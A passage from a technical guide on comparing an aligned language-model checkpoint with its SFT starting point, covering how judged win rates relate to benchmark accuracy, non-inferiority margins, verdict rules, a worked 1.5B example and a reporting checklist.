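| 7B | 67%, 65% | 38%, 47% |

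The correlation r measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, from −1 for an exact falling line to 1 for an exact rising line. Across all eight checkpoints, r between win rate and accuracy is 0.93. But at every size, training raised the win rate and lowered accuracy, so the win rate is not a good substitute for accuracy when comparing checkpoints of the same size. After subtracting each size's average win rate and average accuracy from its checkpoints' scores, r is −0.94.

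To see why the first figure hides the second, write accuracy as A = aS + u and the win rate as W = bS + v, where S is the effect of size and u and v are the effects of training. If the training effects are unrelated to size, then

Cov(A, W) = ab · Var(S) + Cov(u, v)

where Cov is the covariance, the average product of two scores' distances from their means. In the example, these products add up to 1,151, of which size contributes 1,176 and training −25. A developer choosing between the 0.5B and 7B models can rely on the first term. When the two checkpoints are the same size, S cancels and only u and v matter.

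### Evidence from many models

In *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models from Natural Language Processing Benchmarks*, Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues (2025) report that most benchmarks correlated strongly with human judgments. They tested four Llama 2 chat models, with 7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters, on 160 benchmarks. They also paid people to compare the models' answers with GPT-3.5's in 11,291 single-turn and 2,081 longer dialogues, with at least three people judging each pair.

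Four models are very few for a correlation. If two sets of four scores are unrelated and follow bell curves, every value of r from −1 to 1 is equally likely, so r will be above 0.8 one time in ten. Agreement across most of the 160 benchmarks is weaker evidence than it looks, because every benchmark was run on the same four models. If people prefer the larger models and a benchmark also gives them higher scores, a high correlation is almost automatic. All four models had already been through SFT and RLHF, so the study doesn't compare any model before and after that training.

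Schaeffer and colleagues also report that three underlying dimensions capture the pattern of correlations. This was inevitable, because four scores measured from their own average have only three independent values. They also predicted one model's human ratings well from the other three, but they caution against drawing strong conclusions from so few models.

Even in this study, how well human ratings agreed with benchmark scores depended on the kind of prompt. Ratings on safety and adversarial prompts tended to fall as benchmark scores rose. Ratings on open questions and on language assistance, such as making a sentence friendlier, had little relation to most benchmarks.

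Feuer and colleagues found weaker agreement between benchmarks across eight top-performing models. They used two collections of tests with known answers, LiveBench and HELM, and two preference tests. The intervals here come from Fisher's method, a standard method for correlations.

| Pair of tests | Correlation | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LiveBench and HELM | 0.94 | 0.70 to 0.99 |
| Arena-Hard and Chatbot Arena | 0.81 | 0.25 to 0.96 |
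| HELM and Chatbot Arena | 0.68 | −0.05 to 0.94 |
| LiveBench and Chatbot Arena | 0.65 | −0.10 to 0.93 |
| LiveBench and Arena-Hard | 0.51 | −0.30 to 0.89 |
| HELM and Arena-Hard | 0.40 | −0.42 to 0.86 |

It is plausible that tests of the same kind agree best, but eight models are too few to establish it. The true correlation between HELM and Arena-Hard could be strong or even negative. Choosing only top models also lowers correlations, because their general ability varies less. That can't be the whole explanation, since LiveBench and HELM still agreed closely on the same models.

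Feuer and colleagues compared checkpoints before and after DPO, which is closer to what an evaluator does. All six checkpoints have 8 billion parameters, so differences in size can't raise both scores together. The correlation between their world knowledge and Arena-Hard scores is −0.62, with an even wider interval (−0.95 to 0.39) because there are only six checkpoints. But DPO raised the Arena-Hard score and lowered the knowledge score in all three pairs.

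In *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges*, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2025) used 23 models, enough to give more reliable figures, and compared each benchmark's ranking with Chatbot Arena's style-adjusted human ranking. IFEval, which uses a program to score responses, had a rank correlation of 0.92 with the human ranking. The correlation was 0.91 for Arena-Hard and 0.75 for length-controlled AlpacaEval. Several of these correlations were lower than the benchmarks' developers had reported, and Liu and colleagues suggest that the stronger models in their set were harder to rank.

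Their results include four models known to have fewer than 10 billion parameters:

| Model | Chatbot Arena rank | IFEval | Length-controlled AlpacaEval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 9B | 74 | 75.4 | 44.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 96 | 77.1 | 20.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 103 | 79.6 | 24.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 110 | 60.8 | 30.0 |

IFEval ranks the top three models in reverse order. Each benchmark orders only three of the six possible pairs correctly, which is what random guessing would average. Four models are too few to prove much, but they show how there can be a correlation of 0.92 over a wide range and no visible agreement within a narrow one.

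### Models with similar scores

Xu, Gaur and colleagues (2025), in *The Progress Illusion*, measured this effect directly. They compared benchmark rankings with Chatbot Arena's ranking, first for all pairs of models and then only for pairs with similar benchmark scores. Their measure was Kendall's τ, which without ties is

τ = (P − Q) / (P + Q)

where P is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. The share of pairs in the same order is therefore (1 + τ)/2.

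In the table, close pairs are less than 2 points apart, or less than 0.5 on MT-Bench's ten-point scale. Xu and colleagues chose these limits to match the improvements that recent papers typically report. The last column is calculated from τ, ignoring ties.

| Benchmark | τ, all pairs | τ, close pairs | Close pairs in the human order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 0.869 | 0.196 | 60% |
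| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.815 | 0.319 | 66% |
| AlpacaEval 1 | 0.583 | −0.140 | 43% |
| Arena-Hard | 0.773 | 0.207 | 60% |
| MT-Bench | 0.788 | 0.349 | 67% |
| MixEval | 0.808 | 0.384 | 69% |
| MixEval-Hard | 0.867 | 0.076 | 54% |

Length-controlled AlpacaEval agrees with people on about 93% of all pairs but only 60% of close ones. MixEval, which matches real users' questions with benchmark questions that have known answers, shows a similar drop, so the problem isn't limited to benchmarks in which a language model chooses the better answer. WildBench, another preference benchmark, had too few close pairs for this table, but its τ fell from 0.824 over all pairs to 0.440 over pairs up to 10 points apart.

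Some of the drop would occur even if the judge always agreed with people, because the benchmark has a limited number of prompts. Suppose this gives the difference between two models' scores a standard error of 2 points. If the observed gaps are spread evenly between 0 and 2 points, and all true gaps are equally likely beforehand, about 68% of the close pairs will be in the right order. That gives a τ of about 0.37, so a result of 0.196 is not as bad as it looks.

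The human ranking has errors too, and they matter most for close pairs. Models with similar benchmark scores often have similar Arena ratings, so a few more votes could reverse their order. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have questioned the reliability of Arena data, but their τ doesn't separate errors in the human ranking from errors by the judge. Their results are good evidence against treating a 2-point lead on AlpacaEval as an improvement, but they don't show that the judge misses 40% of real differences.

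Most of the close pairs are different models that happen to have similar scores. Two checkpoints of one model could be even harder to rank because their answers are similar.

### Whether another opponent would help

Xu and colleagues also used a public set of 55,000 Arena votes to rank models by their win rates against one opponent at a time. Agreement with the official ranking (τ) ranged from 0.40 when the opponent was the GPT-4 Turbo version that AlpacaEval uses to 0.58 when it was Claude Instant 1. Agreement was generally higher for models close to the opponent in strength. With GPT-4 Turbo as the opponent, it was the highest of any opponent for the top quarter of models but poor for the rest. Each of these rankings used only a fraction of the votes, which probably lowered every τ.

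Changing the opponent made little difference with a language-model judge. Xu and colleagues reran AlpacaEval on 46 models with 20 opponents, sorted into four groups by strength. For every group, average τ was between 0.70 and 0.75 over all pairs, but between −0.01 and 0.14 for pairs less than 2 points apart.

Averaging over several opponents looked more promising on WildBench, which uses three. Its combined score had a τ of 0.455 for close pairs, while none of the three opponents alone had a τ above 0. But the published scores contain only 11 pairs that close. The combined score ranked eight of them as humans did, and coin tosses would do at least as well 11% of the time. Using three opponents also takes three times as many comparisons as using one. When Xu and colleagues mixed opponents in AlpacaEval without adding comparisons, they found no consistent improvement.

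### Nine versions of the same model

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, asked which tests of a reward model predict the result of training with it. They trained the same starting model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with DPO nine times, using a different reward model each time. The starting model generated 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. The answer that the reward model ranked highest became the preferred answer, and the rejected answer came from a random position in the ranking.

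They then put the nine trained models on Chatbot Arena with three untrained ones and collected 12,190 votes from users who didn't know which model was which. The trained models' ratings ran from 1172 to 1216, and the starting model's was 1178. Four of the nine were clearly better than the starting model. Based on the ratings, the best trained model would be expected to win only about 56% of votes against the worst. Even with about 2,000 comparisons per model, each rating had a 95% interval of roughly 10 points either side, which was too wide to separate many of the models ranked next to each other.

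Frick and colleagues had also tested the reward models on 16,038 earlier votes between 20 models. Accuracy was the share of votes, excluding ties, in which the reward model preferred the same answer as the voter. Rank correlation measured whether the reward model put the 20 models in the same order as people did. Accuracy was the best predictor of the trained models' ratings, while rank correlation had almost no relation to them. These are four of the nine reward models, with their results on the harder prompts:

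| Reward model | Accuracy | Rank correlation | Rating after training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 0.93 | 1216 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 62.1% | 0.76 | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 59.1% | 0.69 | 1200 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6% | 0.95 | 1173 |

The Skywork model ranked the 20 models almost perfectly, although it agreed with individual voters little more often than chance. This is possible because the errors in its scores largely cancel when averaged over many answers from each model. During training, however, it was used to choose among 16 answers from the same model, so its ability to rank different models did not help.

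Across all nine reward models, accuracy on the harder prompts correlates at 0.71 with the final rating, while the rank correlation metric correlates at −0.05 with it. With only nine models, the interval for the 0.71 runs from 0.09 to 0.93. The experiment also covers only one starting model and one training method, as Frick and colleagues point out.

Frick and colleagues also tested the reward models on questions with known answers, measuring how often each one preferred a correct answer to an incorrect one. Average accuracy across five benchmarks predicted the human ratings fairly well, and mathematics was the best single subject, but accuracy on human preferences predicted them better. Scores on RewardBench, an older test of reward models, correlated negatively with the ratings. They had deliberately chosen reward models that did well on RewardBench, so there was little variation in those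 scores to predict from.

In a shorter account of *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, Frick, Li and colleagues suggest using accuracy to choose a reward model for training and rank correlation to choose a judge for ranking models. Comparing an SFT checkpoint with its aligned model is a ranking task, but the two models' answers are so similar that accuracy is probably the better guide. A judge's published correlation with Chatbot Arena therefore doesn't replace comparing the judge's choices with people's on the two checkpoints' answers.

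## How to reach a verdict from the two results

A developer with two results can nearly always interpret them in favour of the aligned model. If the win rate rises and GSM8K falls, they can argue that users care more about conversation than arithmetic. If the opposite happens, they can blame the judge. The best protection against this is to decide what each result would mean before anyone has seen it.

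### What to fix before testing

The evaluator should write down the smallest gain in win rate that would matter, the largest acceptable loss on each capability, and which prompts to keep for the final test.

The smallest gain worth accepting depends on how much the aligned model costs to run. A true win rate of 53% may be enough if it costs no more than the SFT checkpoint, but the developer might want 60% if it writes answers twice as long. The developer uses the reserved prompts only after settling on one checkpoint.

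The largest acceptable loss, which statisticians call a non-inferiority margin, should depend on the model's intended use. In a mathematics tutor, a 2-point loss means one more wrong answer in every 50 problems. In a chat product where 5% of prompts involve arithmetic, the same loss means one more wrong answer in every 1,000 prompts, so a wider margin is reasonable.

Another approach is to judge small differences against one that everyone agrees is large. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports gaps of 30 to 48 points between two tiers of models, so it treats 5 points within the upper tier as negligible. It also repeats the test at 3 and 7 points to see whether the conclusion depends on the threshold. For a small model, the reference could be the gap to the next size down. If the 1.5B model scores 15 points above the 0.5B one, a 2-point loss is about an eighth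 of that gap.

A margin chosen after the results can decide the verdict. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) tests whether compressing coding models lowers their scores by less than 3 points, and discloses that this margin was chosen after the data were seen. The adjusted p-value was below 0.001 for the 3B model and 0.051 for both the 1.5B and 7B models. With a very slightly wider margin, the 1.5B and 7B models would also have passed.

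Many developers set no margin. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) audited 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as its original. None stated a margin in advance, and ten gave only a description such as "negligible". Singh argues that the same standard should apply to any two closely related models, including two checkpoints.

The margin also determines how many benchmark questions the evaluator needs. Singh's formula is

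n = (1.645 + 0.842)² · p_d / m²

where m is the margin and p_d is the share of questions that exactly one of the two models gets right. With that many questions, a model that has lost nothing has an 80% chance of passing. (Singh presents this as the requirement for showing that two models are equivalent in both directions. For that purpose it gives only about 60% power, and 80% takes about 1.4 times as many questions.)

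At a 2-point margin, with the typical values of p_d in Singh's data, the number of questions needed is 1,184 for GSM8K, 2,164 for MMLU and 749 for GPQA. GPQA needs the fewest, despite being harder, because compression changed fewer of its outcomes. Preference training can change more outcomes than compression does. If it changes a fifth of them, as in the Qwen3 test described earlier, about 3,100 questions are needed.

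### Gain, loss, no material change or unresolved

After the test, the evaluator puts each result into one of four classes, using the first rule in the table that fits. For a capability, m is the non-inferiority margin; for a win rate, it is the smallest gain above 50% that matters.

| Class | Rule |
| --- | --- |
| No material change | The whole 90% interval lies between −m and +m |
| Gain | The whole 95% interval lies above zero |
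| Loss | The whole 95% interval lies below zero |
| Unresolved | Anything else |

The margin rule uses a 90% interval because each end is used for a separate one-sided test with a 5% risk of error. A capability passes its non-inferiority margin m if the lower end of that interval is above −m, whatever its class. For example, a change with an interval from −1 to +4 points is unresolved but passes a 2-point margin.

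A real change can still be too small to matter. In *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026), Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues stored part of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's working memory at lower precision. Its accuracy over six benchmarks fell by 0.79 points, and with about 25,000 questions the p-value was 0.00002. The 90% interval for the loss is roughly 0.5 to 1.1 points, so the change is not material at a 2-point margin. *NOLLI* (2026), which compares English and Korean versions of puzzles, describes similar results as "statistically distinguishable, practically equivalent", but its 10-point margin would be far too wide for most before-and-after tests.

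A non-significant result means only that the data are compatible with no change, and they may also be compatible with a large one. *Closing the Social-Semantic Gap* (2026) tests whether shortened prompts lead to worse answers. The difference in quality was not significant (p = 0.21), but the study also tested whether the difference was smaller than 1 point, a margin fixed in advance, and the shortened prompts passed (p = 0.010). The reported figures imply a gap of about 0.35 points with a standard error of 0.28. With a margin of half a point, the same data would have failed the second test (p about 0.29), while the result of the first would not have changed.

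*Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) makes the same distinction for a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The model's ratings differed from those of GPT-4o mini by 0.115 on a five-point scale. The 90% interval for the difference, 0.002 to 0.229, fits inside the study's margin of 0.25. This is much better evidence of similar quality than a p-value of about 0.10.

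An evaluator who never set a margin can still report the largest change the data don't rule out. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does this by giving the smallest margin its results would pass. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) points out that such a figure only rules out larger effects and doesn't establish equivalence. If the figure is larger than any margin the evaluator could defend, the result is inconclusive.

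A verdict of "unresolved" is fine to publish. *Hierarchical Alignment* (2025) compares DPO on a selected block of a model's layers with DPO on all of them. For Qwen2.5-7B, it reports the comparison as unresolved under three language-model judges and a human panel. For a Llama model, two judges preferred DPO on all layers, by 6.1 and 7.7 points. The human estimate was in the same direction, but its interval included zero, as there were too few human judgments to confirm the result.

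### What each combination suggests

For each pair of results, the table lists the likely explanations in the order to check them: chance, scoring artefacts, real changes in the model, then the judge's biases.

| Win rate | Benchmark | Likely explanations | Next check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gain | Gain | Lucky choice of checkpoint; benchmark questions in the training data; real improvement | Repeat on reserved prompts and search the training data |
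| Gain | No material change | Clearer or more useful answers; judge favours length or formatting | Compare answers of similar length with the markdown removed |
| Gain | Loss | Scoring program misreads a new answer format; forgetting; judge rewards style | Read the benchmark answers that went from right to wrong |
| Gain | Unresolved | Too few benchmark questions | Add questions, or report the largest loss still possible |
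| Unresolved | Gain | Too few prompts | Run the full planned number of prompts |
| No material change | Gain | Test prompts rarely need the improved skill | Measure the win rate on prompts that do |
| Loss | Gain | Cut-off answers or a wrong template; terse answers; judge penalises a harmless change | Read twenty lost comparisons, then try a second judge |
| Loss | Loss | Wrong template or faulty software; too much training | Print a full prompt, then test an earlier checkpoint |
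| No material change | No material change | Training barely changed the model; gains and losses on different topics cancel | Compare the answers directly and list results by topic |
| Unresolved | Unresolved | Too little data | Collect more before looking for a cause |

Software faults are worth checking for early because they can look like lost capability. When Kübler and colleagues tested a compressed 70-billion-parameter Llama model, accuracy fell from 57% to 18%. They attributed most of the drop to a probable bug in the software running the model, because a spot check with other software showed a much smaller drop.

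Even correct software adds some noise. Kübler and colleagues ran an 8-billion-parameter model twice with an identical command, and 1.3% of the outcomes changed between right and wrong. With different hardware or software, 2.4% to 2.8% changed. The changes largely cancelled out, so average accuracy barely differed, but it's still sensible to run both checkpoints on the same machine.

### An aligned 1.5B model

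Suppose a developer has trained a 1.5B model with DPO and is considering it for a chat product and a mathematics tutor. Before testing, the developer reserves 500 prompts, sets 56% as the smallest win rate that matters, and sets a margin of 2 points on GSM8K. A test with 500 prompts detects a true win rate of 56% about three quarters of the time.

In a pilot on 50 other prompts, the aligned model beats its SFT checkpoint 31 times and loses 19 times. The exact p-value is 0.12 and the interval for the win rate is 48% to 74%, so the result is unresolved.

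On GSM8K's 1,319 problems, the aligned model loses 150 correct answers and gains 111. Accuracy falls by 3.0 points, with a 95% interval from 0.6 to 5.4, which counts as a loss. The 90% interval runs from 0.9 to 5.0, so the model fails the 2-point margin. This doesn't show that the true loss is more than 2 points, because a model also fails when the evidence can't rule out a loss that large. The strict and flexible extraction rules give nearly the same counts, which makes a scoring artefact unlikely.

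The developer then runs the 500 reserved prompts, and the aligned model wins 280 of them, a win rate of 56% (52% to 60%). The exact p-value is about 0.008, so this is a gain, but the true win rate could still be below the 56% the developer wanted.

The aligned model writes longer answers, so the developer looks separately at the 200 prompts on which the two answers have similar lengths. The aligned model wins 104 of these, or 52%, and 176 of the other 300, or 59%. This difference alone doesn't establish that length explains the gain.

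That conclusion is premature. The 6.7-point gap between the two groups has an interval from −2 to 16 points, using Miller's formula for scores on different questions. If the true win rate on the 200 prompts were 56%, a test of that size would reach significance only about 36% of the time. The groups also contain different prompts, and answers of similar length may be more common for short factual questions, where there is less reason to prefer either answer. The subset result is therefore only suggestive, and a proper test would need the matched-length comparison described earlier.

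For the chat product, the developer may conclude that the judge prefers the aligned model on prompts like these, that length may be part of the reason, and that arithmetic has probably got worse. Releasing the model is defensible because, as Kübler and colleagues note, a model can be useful despite some loss of accuracy. But the developer should describe the release as accepting a known loss, because the model did not pass the margin. The model would have passed if the developer had set a 6-point margin for chat beforehand because few users ask for arithmetic, but widening the margin to 6 points now, after seeing the results, would defeat its purpose.

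The developer should keep the SFT checkpoint for the tutor. The aligned model has lost arithmetic accuracy, perhaps by up to 5 points, and its win rate on general prompts is weak evidence that it explains mathematics better. A preference test on mathematics questions that both checkpoints answer correctly would be more relevant.

Adding benchmark questions probably wouldn't get the aligned model to pass. At this rate of disagreement, a model with no true loss would need about 3,060 questions for an 80% chance of passing, more than twice as many as GSM8K has. If the true loss is 3 points, the model won't pass reliably however many questions are used, and showing that the loss exceeds 2 points would take about 12,000 questions. The developer would do better to test an earlier checkpoint or retrain with some arithmetic in the data.

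### Combining the results into one number

A developer with twenty checkpoints may want a single score to rank them. The simplest is

score = preference gain − w · capability loss

where w is how much a point of capability is worth compared with a point of preference. Kim and colleagues use this with w = 1 to define the goal of their data selection. The gain is the rise in the alignment score described earlier, not in a judged win rate, and the loss is the fall in their five-benchmark average.

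The choice of w can decide the ranking. These are their results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after DPO on harmlessness pairs, with the score at two values of w:

| Training data | Preference gain | Capability loss | Score, w = 1 | Score, w = 0.25 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All pairs | 8.67 | 5.42 | 3.25 | 7.32 |
| Random 5% | 7.00 | 1.08 | 5.92 | 6.73 |
| 5% chosen by BALIGN | 10.82 | 0.93 | 9.89 | 10.59 |

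The random sample beats the full dataset only if w is above about 0.38. BALIGN comes first at any weight because it has both the largest gain and the smallest loss. Kim and colleagues also plot the two measures against each other and look for the Pareto frontier, the set of models that no other model beats on both. This removes clearly inferior checkpoints without choosing a value for w, but it doesn't rank the ones that remain.

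Equal weights are no more neutral than other weights, because their effect depends on the unit used to measure preference. The invented 1.5B model's win rate is 6 points above an even split, so with w = 1 its score is 6 − 3 = +3. Measuring preference as wins minus losses doubles its weight, because the same result becomes 12 points and the score becomes 12 − 3 = +9.

Averaging capabilities can also hide a loss on one of them. Suppose the 1.5B model was also tested on MMLU, where it lost 700 correct answers and gained 700. Kübler and colleagues propose three ways of testing several benchmarks together, and for these counts they give very different results:

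| Test | What it does | One-sided p-value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pooled | Treats all the questions as one benchmark | 0.18 |
| Fisher's method | Combines the separate p-values | 0.03 |
| Max drop | Tests the largest standardised fall, allowing for the number of benchmarks | 0.02 |

The pooled test misses the GSM8K loss because the MMLU changes add noise without adding to the fall. It works best when a loss is spread over many benchmarks, and it gave the tiny p-value for the 0.79-point fall. Max drop works best when only one benchmark falls, and Fisher's method is a compromise between the two. Kübler and colleagues suggest flagging a model if any of the three tests is significant, which can raise the risk of a false alarm from 5% to at most 15%.

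Some dimensions are also harder to measure than others. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026) trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA with several methods, including DPO, KTO (which learns from answers labelled good or bad, without pairs) and PPO (a reinforcement learning algorithm common in RLHF). They scored factuality, safety, conciseness, diversity and "proactivity" (offering a useful alternative when refusing a harmful request). They measured how often a 70-billion-parameter Llama model judged an answer to be at least as good as a reference answer.

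No method was best at everything. DPO and KTO kept their factual accuracy best on unfamiliar kinds of prompt. DPO was also the most proactive on those prompts but wrote long answers, while PPO best balanced proactivity and brevity. On 1,000 harmful requests, the SFT checkpoint complied with 91%, KTO with 37%, DPO with 2.6% and PPO with 0.4%. Unlike the others, the SFT checkpoint was trained without safety data, so its 91% is weak evidence about SFT as a method. A developer of a public chatbot could reasonably rule out KTO on safety alone, despite its factual accuracy.

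The judge agreed with people on 98.4% of safety labels, 77.6% of factuality labels and only 63.2% of conciseness labels. Since there were two possible labels, 63.2% may not be much better than chance. An average of the five scores would give the conciseness score as much weight as the far more reliable safety score.

There is still a good case for combining the two results into a single score. Automatic searches over training settings need one number to maximise. Developers who publish the weights beforehand can't later emphasise whichever result turns out well. A score also changes only slightly between losses of 1.9 and 2.1 points, whereas a strict 2-point limit passes the first and fails the second. Developers who reject explicit weights still have to trade one result against the other, often without stating how.

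The main alternative is to set a minimum for each essential capability and rank the remaining checkpoints by win rate:

choose the highest W among checkpoints whose loss on every capability k is shown to be below m_k

Setting minimums is better when a gain elsewhere can't make up for a loss, such as weaker arithmetic in a tutor or more compliance with harmful requests in a public chatbot. The minimums can include practical limits too. *A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework of Alignment Techniques for LLMs* (Azmat, Abbas and colleagues, 2025) measures response time and memory use alongside quality, and either can rule out a model meant for a phone.

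A developer who sets too many minimum scores will reject good models. If a checkpoint has lost no capability and has an 80% chance of passing each of five independent tests, it has only a 33% chance of passing them all. Minimums for one or two essential capabilities are usually enough. If the developer cares about more than the win rate, a weighted score is a reasonable way to rank the checkpoints that meet the minimums.

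### What to report

Readers need enough detail to repeat the calculations and apply their own margin. Benchmark results therefore need to include the number of correct answers lost and gained as well as the change in accuracy. Singh examined 1,707 comparisons between compressed models and their originals. The two scores were identical in 145 of them, but in 128 of those the models got different questions right.

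Miller recommends giving the difference between two models with its standard error, its confidence interval and the correlation between their scores. If a report gives only the two separate standard errors and the correlation ρ, a reader can still recover the standard error of the difference:

SE = √( SE_A² + SE_B² − 2ρ · SE_A · SE_B )

Releasing the result for each question is better still. The file is usually only a few megabytes, but none of the 16 claims in Singh's audit came with per-question results for the relevant tasks.

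The number of training runs matters because the worse method can win when each is run only once. Singh compared two compression methods using five random samples of calibration data. In five of eight combinations of model and benchmark, the better method changed between samples. DPO runs with different seeds can vary too, as Li's two 3B runs showed.

This checklist is filled in for the invented 1.5B model, with plausible details added where the example gave none.

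| Item | What the developer reports |
| --- | --- |
| Counts | 280 wins, 220 losses and no ties on 500 prompts; 150 answers lost and 111 gained on GSM8K's 1,319 problems |
| Intervals | Win rate 52% to 60%; GSM8K loss 0.6 to 5.4 points |
| Margins | Smallest useful win rate 56% and largest acceptable GSM8K loss 2 points, both fixed before testing |
| Opponent | The SFT checkpoint from which DPO started, with one answer per prompt from each model |
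| Judge | Exact model version and date, full judging prompt, answer order, tie rule and agreement with human labels |
| Templates and settings | Chat template, system prompt, temperature, length limit, worked examples, extraction rule and software versions |
| Training seeds | One run, so the results apply to this checkpoint and not to DPO in general |
| Checkpoints tried | Four, compared on separate development prompts; only the chosen one used the 500 reserved prompts |
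| Other tests | The 50-prompt pilot (31 wins) and the similar-length subset (104 of 200), labelled as exploratory |
| Saved outputs | Every answer, verdict and benchmark result |
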